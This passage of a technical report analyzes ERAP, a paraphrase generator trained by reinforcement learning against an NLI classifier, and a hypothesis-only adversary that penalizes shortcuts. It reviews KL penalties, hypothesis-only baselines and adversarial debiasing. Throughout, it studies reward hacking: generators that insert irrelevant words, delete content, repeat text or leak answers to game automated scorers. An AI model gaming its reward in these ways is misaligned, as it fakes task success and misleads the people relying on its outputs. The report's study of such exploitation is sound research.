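Here R is the reward for output y given source x, P is the probability that the current generator assigns to the output, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before reinforcement learning. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, so researchers call this a KL penalty. ERAP's objective has no KL penalty.

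The penalty makes it costly to produce outputs that the starting generator would rarely have written. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, sets out what happens between two outputs if training reaches its optimum:

P(y₁) / P(y₂) = P₀(y₁) / P₀(y₂) · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β )

If the starting generator gives the deletion and the honest paraphrase from the example above equal probability, only the reward determines which one training favors. Their rewards differ by 0.08, so the deletion ends up about five times as likely as the paraphrase with β = 0.05, and about 3,000 times as likely with β = 0.01. ERAP's pre-training included millions of paraphrases that leave something out, so the starting generator may not give deletions an unusually low probability.

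An irrelevant word incurs a larger penalty, but only once per sentence. If training raises the probability of "desert" at some position from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the logarithm of the ratio is about 8.5. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.085, while an increase in consistency from 0.2 to 1 would add 0.32 to ERAP's reward. A larger β would make the penalty exceed the gain, but it would also discourage apt words that the starting generator rarely used. As Wang and colleagues point out, the penalty does not depend on whether a departure from the starting model makes the text better or worse.

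In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the ellipses spread despite a penalty with β = 0.1. The penalty also failed when they trained a German-to-English system on BLEURT, a scorer that predicts human ratings of translations. The average BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became more and more repetitive, even with a large β. BLEURT's training data contained hardly any translations this repetitive, and BLEURT didn't score repetitive translations lower. Long translations in which over 40% of the three-word sequences were repeats averaged 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with under 20%.

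Pang and colleagues raise further objections. When good examples are scarce, the starting generator may be poor, and keeping the trained generator close to it prevents improvement. The starting generator may also favor bad outputs, such as very short or repetitive ones. Choosing β requires some other measure of quality, because one can't tell from the reward when the generator has begun to exploit it.

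Later results with the penalty are mixed to poor. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model against a language-model judge, with penalty weights β from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar exploitation at every setting. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without the penalty reduced the share of shortcuts under some conditions. Raising β to 0.3 there removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty kept the model close to its original mix of good and bad solutions.

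Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if very large reward errors are common enough, a generator can obtain an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without being any more useful than the starting model. ERAP's score can't exceed 1, which rules out this extreme case. But Pang and colleagues' Sudoku rewards couldn't exceed 1 either, and most of the grids were still invalid.

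### Repairing the scorers

Pang and colleagues think it is more effective to repeatedly collect human ratings of the generator's latest outputs and retrain the scorer on them. This corrects the scorer's errors where the generator is exploiting them, but for translation it requires bilingual annotators in every round. They also suggest training the generator only on existing texts, which gives it less opportunity to search for errors, and adding a discriminator that tells generated text from real text.

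Retraining a scorer on known shortcuts does not always stop a generator from exploiting it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a scorer on shortcuts that had appeared in counseling and creative-writing tasks. The scorer's accuracy on its test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the generator continued to exploit it. Separate penalties for the shortcuts, updated as new ones appeared, worked better, but they can only address a shortcut after the generator has begun to use it.

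One can also average several scorers that measure the same quality. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this reduced exploitation but left some shortcuts in place, because all the scorers made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As the number of scorers grows, independent errors cancel out, but the average still contains any error the scorers share. In ERAP, a larger group of NLI classifiers might make fewer errors on "with mexico", but they would presumably all agree with the oracle on "a desert man and a woman", where the oracle is right.

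## What can a classifier tell from the hypothesis alone?

The idea behind ERAP's adversary began as a test of NLI datasets. An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so a classifier that reads only one of them should do little better than always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) checked whether this was true. Rachel Rudinger worked on that paper and later on ERAP.

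InferSent is a classifier that turns the premise and the hypothesis into one vector each and predicts the label from the two vectors. The hypothesis-only model is InferSent with the premise removed, trained on hypotheses and labels alone. On Bowman and colleagues' caption corpus, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), it was right 69.00% of the time. Always guessing the most common label gives 34.28%, and the best classifiers that saw both sentences reached 89.3%.

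Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. The table shows five of the ten.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote one for each label | 69.00% | 34.28% |
| MultiNLI | The same method, with premises from fiction, letters, speech and other genres | 55.52% | 35.45% |
| SPR | Templates filled in from linguistic annotations | 86.57% | 65.44% |
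| FN+ | A program replaced a word in the premise | 61.11% | 57.48% |
| SICK | Rules rewrote captions, and people labeled the pairs | 56.87% | 56.87% |

Several kinds of cue are at work. In SNLI, single words give the label away. Poliak and colleagues measured this as the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that they counted were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping".

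In SPR, the cue is general knowledge. The model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", and a reader can judge both without a premise.

In FN+, the cue is bad grammar. Replacing a word often produced sentences like "That is the road the system works", which were usually labeled as not entailed. Among 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labeled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 that it correctly labeled as not entailed. A hypothesis-only model can therefore respond to bad grammar as well as to particular words.

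### The habits of crowd workers

In the same year, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got much the same result with fastText, a far simpler model that classifies a sentence only by the words and pairs of adjacent words it contains. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI hypotheses correctly and about 53% of those in MultiNLI.

They attributed this to the way crowd workers write when they have to produce many sentences quickly. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed sentence was "There are at least three people on a loading dock". The neutral one gave the woman a motive, "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction said that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks". The same strategies recur throughout the corpus:

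| Label | Common strategy | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Use a more general word, or drop a number or someone's gender | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least |
| Neutral | Add a quality, a reason or a purpose | tall, sad, favorite, because |
| Contradiction | Deny the scene, or describe something incompatible with it | nobody, no, sleeping, cat |

"Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may also have contributed, since their example about two dogs in a field used "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and added "to catch a stick" for neutral.

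Length is another cue. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, which suggests that workers often just deleted words from the premise. ERAP's generator learned the same shortcut for forward entailment.

The problem is that "animal" appears much more often under one label than under the others. This doesn't make any individual example wrong, since a dog is an animal and a classifier ought to learn that. Filtering doesn't easily fix the imbalance. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

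### What the test can prove

If a hypothesis-only model does well, the hypotheses must contain cues to the label, but a classifier that sees both sentences might not use those cues.

Gururangan and colleagues thought that full classifiers, which see both the premise and the hypothesis, rely on cues in the hypothesis. They split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only model got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full classifiers scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. But the hard examples may be more difficult for other reasons too, so the gap doesn't measure reliance on cues.

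A more direct test is to change the premise and leave the hypothesis alone. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports this test on 300 SNLI examples, with the premises edited by hand. Either a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labeled each original example correctly. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise, in which the girl walks an ox through a green field, was edited so that the ox carries her through the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

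After the edit, a RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI predicted the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. That figure is rough, since there were just 50 examples of each change. It matters for ERAP because the oracle must also distinguish neutral from entailment to tell reverse entailment from equivalence. If added detail makes an output sound neutral, the oracle may label it neutral too often, though its larger size and more varied training data may help.

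Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset, which should almost always make the pair neutral, and counted how often a classifier changed an earlier prediction of entailment or contradiction. Classifiers trained on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset with weaker cues, did so at least 97% of the time, while those trained on MultiNLI did so between 46.9% and 81.8% of the time. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0, models could score very highly from part of the input, but models trained on the full input still detected more than 97% of the swaps.

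The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper is therefore too optimistic as a general rule. Strong cues in the data sometimes lead a classifier to ignore the premise, so one has to test the classifier to find out whether it does. Passing the swap test isn't conclusive, because a classifier that only checks whether two sentences share words would also detect a random premise.

Researchers now apply the same distinction to language models that judge other AI systems. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests judges that look for the error in the record of an AI agent's work. It moves a cue elsewhere in the record, leaves the error in place, and checks whether the judge's answer shifts to the cue's new location.

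A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only model fails on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with two altered versions of SNLI. The first contains three copies of every hypothesis, one for each label, with the name of the label in place of the premise. A hypothesis-only model can't do better than chance on this dataset, but a classifier that sees the premise can read the answer there.

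A premise-only model would expose that trick, so the second version put a code word in each sentence, and only the two words together identified the label. For example, A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D and contradiction if it contained F.

Feng and colleagues found a natural counterpart in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model was right 70.10% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so one extra word solved 15% of the examples that had seemed hard. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". Children in SNLI who face a camera are usually smiling, and the model correctly chose contradiction, though a person would learn nothing useful from that word.

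### Training a classifier to ignore the cues

Once a hypothesis-only model can detect cues, it can also serve as an opponent in training. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derived such a method from an unusual starting point. An ordinary classifier predicts the label from the premise and the hypothesis. They asked what would happen if a model had to predict the premise P from the hypothesis H and the label y, since a word like "nobody" would then be of little help. By Bayes' rule,

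log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H) + log p(P | H)

They treated the last term as a constant. An ordinary classifier already maximizes the first term, and the second is the log-probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to the correct label. Training with this formula therefore pushes the classifier to predict the label well from both sentences while making it hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

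To put this into practice, they attached a small hypothesis-only classifier to the part of InferSent that turns the hypothesis into a vector, called the encoder. The two then train against each other through gradient reversal, a technique that Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky published in 2015:

1. The encoder produces a vector for the hypothesis, and the hypothesis-only classifier predicts the label from it.
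2. The classifier updates its own parameters in the usual way, to predict better next time.
3. Before the gradient reaches the encoder, the method multiplies it by a negative number, so the encoder changes in whatever direction makes the classifier's prediction worse.
4. Meanwhile, the main classifier, which sees both vectors, sends the encoder an ordinary gradient that preserves what it needs for the task.

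Belinkov and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem. Each premise and hypothesis was a single letter, *a* or *b*, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if the letters matched. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also had a *c* attached. An ordinary classifier learned to rely on the *c* and scored 50% on test pairs without it. A classifier trained with strong enough gradient reversal scored 100%.

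The result was weaker on real data. Models trained on SNLI were tested on 12 other test sets, most of which have different cues or none. Accuracy rose on nine of them, but by less than two points on eight of those nine. On the hard part of SNLI, where ignoring the cues should have helped most, accuracy fell from 68.02% to 66.27%.

A companion paper by the same group, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), suggests a reason. After adversarial training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on its vectors. The original adversarial classifier had performed badly, as intended, but the new one did almost as well as a hypothesis-only model trained in the ordinary way. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular classifier, but its vectors still contained cues that another could use.

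The cues are hard to remove in this setup. Even an encoder with random parameters allowed a new classifier to reach 63.26% accuracy, probably because InferSent starts from fixed, pre-trained word vectors that already distinguish "nobody" from "animal". A second method, which penalized the classifier for getting the right label with a random premise, could remove more of the cues, but accuracy on SNLI fell from 84.22% to 78.30%.

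In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) used up to 20 adversaries at once. They then froze the encoder, trained 20 new classifiers on its vectors and reported the best one's accuracy, so a lower accuracy means that less of the cue remained. Chance accuracy is about 34%.

| Numbers per sentence vector | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
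|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| 512 | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% |
| 2,048 | 66% | 62% | 58% | 53% |

A longer vector can encode a cue in more places, so more adversaries are needed to remove it. Belinkov and colleagues used one adversary with a vector of 2,048 numbers, the setting where a single adversary is least effective.

The new classifiers in this table were all linear, so they could only weight and add up the numbers in the vector. Stacey and colleagues also trained a small multi-layer network on the 512-number vectors from a model trained with five linear adversaries. It recovered 66%, compared with 44% for a linear classifier, so much of the cue had survived in a form that linear classifiers couldn't detect. Using multi-layer adversaries as well lowered the 66% only to 60%.

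The extra adversaries still helped somewhat in practice. Across 13 test sets, accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points with 20 adversaries and 1.6 points with one. On the hard part of SNLI, accuracy rose by about 1.6 points with 20 adversaries.

Other methods change what the classifier learns from each example instead of changing the encoder. Product-of-experts training multiplies the probabilities from a hypothesis-only model and the main classifier to make a joint prediction. If the hypothesis-only model already gets an example right, the main classifier learns little from it. In Stacey and colleagues' comparison, an earlier version of this method gained 4.2 points on the hard part of SNLI but lost 3.9 on SNLI as a whole.

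Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports a much smaller loss of accuracy, with 89.10% on SNLI compared with 89.30% for ordinary training. The classifier agreed with a hypothesis-only model on 45.00% of examples, down from 49.85%. The method gives less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, and doesn't multiply any predictions despite its name.

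This is weak evidence that the classifier relies less on cues. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as that model is right, but Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. If 45.8% is correct, the 45.00% agreement is close to ideal. If 57.7% is correct, even the classifier with ordinary training agreed less often than a perfect one would. The example weights Mathew prints also differ by a factor of about nine, while the stated formula gives a factor of about three and a half.

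Elazar and colleagues got better results with a simpler remedy. They paired MultiNLI hypotheses with random premises, labeled the pairs neutral, and added them to the training data. One classifier then detected 99.7% of swapped premises, up from 71.5%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

### When the model in training writes the hypotheses

All these methods treat the hypotheses as fixed. Crowd workers had already written them, so researchers could only change how a classifier processed them.

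Hypotheses written by language models are even easier to label without the premise than those written by people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral essentially the same instructions as the SNLI workers. Hypothesis-only classifiers labeled 86% to 96% of the models' sentences correctly, compared with 72% of the workers'. For each model, ten words were enough to label more than 60% correctly. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses, mostly to contradict a caption about people doing something else.

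Some of these habits match those of the crowd workers. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's sentences, a higher share than on SNLI itself. Nobody had trained these models to score well with an NLI classifier, whereas ERAP's generator is trained to do so through reinforcement learning.

In ERAP, the generator's output takes the place of the hypothesis. The human-written sentences in SICK are probably not the source of any give-away words, since Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model did no better on that dataset than always guessing the most common label. If the output alone reveals the requested relation, the cue more likely comes from the generator. Sancheti and colleagues could therefore use a hypothesis-only model as an adversary against the generator instead of a classifier's encoder. An encoder can keep information about a word like "desert"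 in a part of its vector where the adversary fails to detect it, but a generator that loses reward for the word can stop writing it.

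## How does a hypothesis-only adversary change the reward?

To influence a generator, a hypothesis-only model has to grade individual outputs, whereas testing a dataset requires only an accuracy figure. ERAP uses the probability that the adversary gives to the requested relation as the grade, and subtracts it from the consistency score. The adversary is a RoBERTa classifier the same size as the oracle's, but it chooses among only the three relations a user can request.

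### How the two models train

Sancheti and colleagues train the generator and the adversary in turns:

1. The generator receives source sentences with requested relations and writes outputs.
2. The oracle reads each source together with its output and names the relation between them.
3. The adversary reads only the output, predicts the oracle's label and updates its parameters to predict better next time.
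4. The generator writes more outputs. The scorers grade them, and the adversary's penalty lowers some of the grades.
5. The generator updates its parameters to increase the reward, and the cycle starts again.

Belinkov and colleagues could pass their adversary's gradient directly to the encoder. Gradients cannot pass through a generator's words, so ERAP uses the adversary as another scorer.

The adversary's loss for a source x and an output y is

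L(A) = −Σ O(c | x, y) · log A(c | y)

where the sum runs over the three relations c, O is the oracle's verdict and A is the adversary's probability. If the oracle simply names one relation, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the adversary gave to that relation. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61.

The oracle stays the same, but the generator's outputs change as it learns. If the generator starts using "desert" when asked for reverse entailment, the adversary's training data soon contains many sentences with that word and that label.

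Sancheti and colleagues don't state how many updates each model makes before the other is updated. They also don't explain what the adversary learns from an output that the oracle classifies as contradictory, neutral or invalid, since none of the adversary's three labels fits. On the simplest reading of the formula, such an output adds nothing to the loss.

The penalty for an output y and a requested relation r is

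penalty = A(r | y) if r is the adversary's most likely relation, and 0 otherwise

Sancheti and colleagues waive the penalty in the second case because they take a wrong prediction to mean that the generator has used no shortcut. It could also mean that the adversary hasn't learned the shortcut yet.

The rule makes the penalty discontinuous. The most likely of the three labels has a probability of at least one third, so the penalty is either zero or at least one third. When two labels are almost tied at 0.5, a trivial change of wording can add or remove a penalty of about 0.5.

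The full combined score is

f = 0.4 · (consistency − penalty) + 0.4 · similarity + 0.2 · diversity

The similarity gate also applies to the penalty, so an output that fails the gate scores 0, while one that passes can score as low as −0.28. This worst case occurs when the adversary gives the requested relation a probability of 1 and the oracle gives it a probability of 0. It should be rare, but in that case copying the source word for word would have scored higher.

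### A worked example

Take a shortcut and an honest paraphrase that both answer the same request. The numbers are invented.

| | Consistency | Similarity | Diversity | Score without adversary | Penalty | Score with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Honest paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Without the adversary, the shortcut's reward is 0.10 higher than the honest paraphrase's. The penalty has a weight of 0.4, so the honest paraphrase earns the higher reward if the shortcut's penalty exceeds its own by more than 0.25. Here the difference is 0.50, so the honest paraphrase comes out ahead.

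The honest paraphrase is also penalized, because the adversary assigns the requested relation a slightly higher probability than the other two. If the adversary had assigned another relation a probability of 0.45, the honest paraphrase would have had no penalty and kept its reward of 0.66.

ERAP scores random completions of each unfinished sentence, so the penalty can also apply to a particular word. Suppose completions from just before the word "desert" average 0.50 for consistency and 0.40 for the penalty, and those from just after it average 0.95 and 0.90. Without the adversary, the rise in consistency would give the word a reward of 0.4 · 0.45 = 0.18. The rise in the penalty subtracts 0.4 · 0.50 = 0.20, so the word's reward is −0.02 and it becomes slightly less probable.

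### What the difference measures

Sancheti and colleagues introduce the penalty to discourage shortcuts but don't analyze it mathematically. The derivation below is this report's interpretation of their loss. It assumes that the adversary is ideal, with unlimited capacity and data, and that one of the three relations always holds. It also ignores the rule that waives the penalty.

The same output can come from different sources. Let P(x′ | y) be the probability that the source was x′, given that the generator wrote y. The adversary sees only y, so it has to make one prediction for all these sources, and its average loss is smallest when that prediction equals the oracle's average verdict:

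A\*(r | y) = Σ P(x′ | y) · O(r | x′, y)

where the sum runs over the possible sources x′. Subtracting this from the consistency score leaves

O(r | x, y) − A\*(r | y)

which is the oracle's verdict for the actual source minus its average verdict for all the sources that could have led to this output. The reward keeps only what the actual source adds.

If the generator writes "a desert man" only to satisfy requests for reverse entailment, and the oracle accepts it every time, the verdict and the average are both close to 1. Their difference is close to 0, so the generator no longer gains anything from the consistency score by adding "desert".

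The adversary may not penalize a drastic deletion more than a good paraphrase. One of the outputs without the adversary was *a shirtless man escorts a horse*, for a source in which the horse pulls a carriage along a road. The same sentence would be a good equivalent paraphrase of "a shirtless man is escorting a horse". If the generator wrote it equally often for both sources and the oracle was always certain, the ideal adversary would give each relation a probability of 0.5, and both outputs would earn 0.5. The adversary doesn't see the source, so it can't detect the missing carriage. It can only learn which relation is usually requested when the generator writes sentences of this kind.

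The logarithmic version of the difference has a standard meaning in information theory. Let L be the oracle's label, X the source and Y the output. If L follows the oracle's probabilities, then

average of [ log O(L | X, Y) − log A\*(L | Y) ] = H(L | Y) − H(L | X, Y) = I(L; X | Y)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I(L; X | Y) is conditional mutual information, the amount that the source reveals about the label to someone who already knows the output. With three equally common relations and an oracle that is always certain, it ranges from 0 bits, when the output gives the label away, to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when the output reveals nothing. The chain rule of information theory shows what the adversary removes:

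I(L; X, Y) = I(L; Y) + I(L; X | Y)

The left side is the total information about the label from the source and output together. The first term on the right is the information from the output alone, and the second is what the source adds once the output is known.

ERAP subtracts probabilities instead of logarithms. Averaged in the same way, this difference equals the variance across sources of the oracle's probabilities for one output, summed over the three relations. It is also zero when the source makes no difference, but it is less sensitive to extreme cases. If the oracle gives the requested relation a probability of 0.9 and the adversary gives it 0.01, the difference in probability is 0.89, while the difference in natural logarithms is 4.5. A logarithmic reward would therefore give the generator a large reward for outputs that mislead the adversary.

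Both averages use labels that follow the oracle's probabilities, whereas ERAP scores the relation the user requested. The labels match the requested relations only to the extent that the outputs satisfy the requests.

*UpSkill* (2026) uses a similar reward. It gives a language model a prompt and the number of a "skill", and rewards responses that depend on that number. To compute the reward, it divides each token's probability under the given skill by the token's average probability under all skills, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The average reward estimates the mutual information between response and skill for a given prompt.

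At first sight, ERAP's adversary does the opposite, since it penalizes outputs that reveal the request. But if ERAP assigned the requests R to sources at random and every output satisfied its request, the information that remains after the adversary's subtraction would be

I(R; X | Y) = I(R; Y | X) − I(R; Y)

The first term on the right is the quantity that *UpSkill* rewards, with the request as the skill and the source as the prompt. A good paraphraser should write different paraphrases for different requests about the same source, and ERAP still rewards this. It subtracts only what a reader could tell about the request from the paraphrase without seeing the source.

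### Why the penalty is not a baseline

Researchers also commonly subtract an average, called a baseline, from the reward to reduce noise in reinforcement learning. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021), for example, samples several replies to the same conversation and subtracts their average score from each reply's score. This makes the updates steadier without changing which replies the training favors.

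The adversary's penalty looks similar but works differently. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the condition for a harmless baseline b: once the prompt is known, b must not depend on the sampled output. Its contribution to the gradient is then

b · E[ ∇ log P(y | x) ] = 0

because the probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1. ERAP's penalty depends on the output, so it doesn't drop out, and it changes which outputs the generator learns to prefer. The same is true of the ideal adversary, although its penalty is an average.

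*RLPR* (2025) trains a language model to reason before answering. The reward is the probability of the correct answer after the reasoning minus its probability without any reasoning. This subtracts what the question alone reveals, whereas ERAP subtracts what the generated text alone reveals. By Han and Hu's condition, *RLPR*'s subtraction would be a pure baseline if the method didn't also set negative differences to zero. The subtraction could not discourage reasoning that simply states the answer, because such reasoning would raise the first probability and leave the second unchanged.

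### Honest outputs also carry cues

The penalty applies to every cue that reveals the relation, including cues that result from doing the task correctly. An output that contains less information than its source tends to be shorter and to use more general words, and one that contains more tends to be longer. If an adversary learns these patterns from genuine paraphrases, it penalizes outputs that are what the user requested. The generator can then get a higher reward by padding its forward entailments or by choosing an unusually specific word where a general one would be right.

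Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, describe the same difficulty in a dataset of tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They found that a language model could use 0.649 bits of information about the label from the full tweets and 0.563 bits, or 87% as much, from the offensive words alone. A classifier that ignored these words would be worse at identifying offensive tweets, but one that relied on them entirely would miss subtler hate speech. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest two tests, one to check that the words are informative and another to check that they aren't sufficient. ERAP's penalty has no such second threshold and applies to any cue that makes the requested relation the most likely one.

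Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, use a penalty that leaves more room for legitimate cues. Their generator rewrites mathematics problems so that other language models can solve them more easily. It earns a reward when the solver gets the right answer, and it can cheat by putting the answer into the rewritten problem. A separate language model therefore measures the perplexity of the correct answer, which is low when the answer is easy to predict, before and after the rewrite. The penalty applies only if

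perplexity given the original problem / perplexity given the rewritten problem > threshold

A clear rewrite should make the answer somewhat more predictable, and the threshold allows for that. Dividing by the rewritten problem's perplexity also keeps a problem with an obvious answer from counting against the generator.

Without this penalty, accuracy on validation problems rose quickly at first and declined later in training. Final accuracy was modestly lower than with the penalty in all six comparisons (two benchmarks with three solvers), by 0.6 to 2.2 points. But the method needs a correct answer to look for, and its fixed judge can't learn to detect new shortcuts, as ERAP's adversary might.

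### When the adversary is too strong

An ideal adversary would be a poor choice in practice. In ERAP, outputs are whole sentences with specific content, and most of them probably have only one plausible source among the training sentences. An adversary with enough capacity could work out that source, judge the pair as the oracle does and predict the verdict every time. The penalty would then cancel the consistency score completely, leaving

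f = 0.4 · similarity + 0.2 · diversity

and the generator would have no reason to follow the requested relation.

Because ERAP's training set is small and each pair has a fixed request, the generator is trained on the same sources with the same requests again and again. This makes it easier for an adversary to learn that sentences about a certain scene usually have a certain label, even if their wording contains no shortcut. Sancheti and colleagues include forward-entailment pairs in both directions, which makes it harder to tell forward from reverse entailment by topic. But an equivalent pair stays equivalent when reversed, so its topic could still reveal its label. Giving each source a random request every time would remove this cue.

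The adversary can also memorize outputs. If it grades sentences it has just trained on, it may reproduce their labels without having learned any general pattern. Grading only new outputs would reduce this problem, but Sancheti and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to reason about limited adversaries. Its example is an encrypted message, which in ordinary information theory carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it.

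Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. The uncertainty that remains about a label L after seeing Y is the smallest average loss that any predictor f in the family can reach:

H_V(L | Y) = min over f in V of average[ −log f(L | Y) ]

If the family is unrestricted, this becomes ordinary entropy. A larger family can detect more, but Xu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error grows with the family's complexity and shrinks with more data. A complex predictor trained on few examples may therefore seem to find information that isn't there.

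The useful adversary is therefore one that detects "desert" but fails to reconstruct the source. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for judging explanations of answers, deliberately chose a small model, fastText, to find words that give the answer away, on the grounds that a small model can't learn to reason and has to rely on shortcuts. ERAP's adversary, by contrast, is as large as the classifier in its oracle. But a small model misses subtler patterns. Stacey and colleagues found that a multi-layer network recovered cues that linear adversaries had overlooked. Neither choice is safe, then, without a check on its effects.

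### When the generator changes its tricks

Because the adversary trains on the generator's outputs, it can only respond to a shortcut after the generator has begun to use it. Suppose outputs containing "desert" get a high reward until the adversary learns to associate the word with reverse entailment. The generator then switches to "with mexico", and the adversary learns that shortcut too. If "desert" no longer appears in its training data, the adversary may gradually lose the earlier association, and the generator can then use the word again. Training the adversary on a mixture of old and new outputs should make this cycle harder to sustain.

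The generator could also vary its tricks within a single round. If it inserted a different irrelevant word into every sentence, no single word would occur often enough to predict the label. A RoBERTa classifier might still recognize odd sentences in general, much as bad grammar helped Poliak and colleagues' model on FN+. However, oddness would lower the reward only while it predicted the requested relation. If the generator wrote equally odd sentences for all three relations, it would avoid that penalty.

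The generator can also exploit the rule that waives the penalty when the adversary predicts the wrong relation. When the request is for forward entailment, the generator can produce a correct output that resembles a typical reverse entailment, perhaps because it is long and full of adjectives. Such an output might be perfectly good, but training would favor its style because it misleads the adversary.

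### Grouping outputs instead of subtracting a penalty

Research on explanations deals differently with text that gives the label away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a language model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. Measuring only the observer's accuracy would favor explanations that simply state the answer. But the researchers didn't want to penalize every explanation that reveals it, because good ones usually do. They estimated that human explanations gave the answer away about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions and about 97% in SNLI.

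They trained another language model as the observer, called the simulator, and had it predict each answer from three kinds of input: the question with the explanation, the question alone and the explanation alone. If the third prediction was correct, the explanation counted as leaking. They then computed the benefit of the explanations separately for each group:

benefit = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

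Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the average of the two benefits, with equal weight for both groups however many explanations each contains.

Suppose 900 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 90% to 98%, while another 100 don't leak and lower it from 70% to 60%. Accuracy over all 1,000 rises by 6.2 points. LAS gives both groups equal weight, so it averages +8 and −10 to get −1 point, and the leaking explanations don't outweigh the others by being more numerous.

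Leaking explanations still count in LAS, and they can even score well if the question alone was hard to answer. ERAP's penalty would take the leak itself as grounds for a lower reward. As a way of measuring quality, grouping is therefore fairer to honest text that contains cues, but it has weaknesses of its own:

- The rarer group can make the score unstable. At 97% leakage, half the score depends on 3% of the explanations.
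- If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined. Jiang and colleagues encountered this when they added a sentence stating the answer to each human explanation.
- The simulator can misjudge leakage. In 600 cases that Hase and colleagues checked by hand, they found leaks in 428, and the simulator had missed 87 of them.

The last figure also casts doubt on ERAP's assumption that a wrong prediction means no shortcut.

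Jiang and colleagues instead neutralize the leaking words and keep the rest. fastText identifies the words, a second model rewrites them to suggest different answers, and the evaluator learns to ignore whatever changes between versions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, human explanations scored 0.115, the same explanations with the answer added scored 0.119, and the bare answer scored 0.038. Without the treatment for leakage, the scores were 0.121, 0.673 and 0.673, so once the answer was stated, the explanation made no difference to the score.

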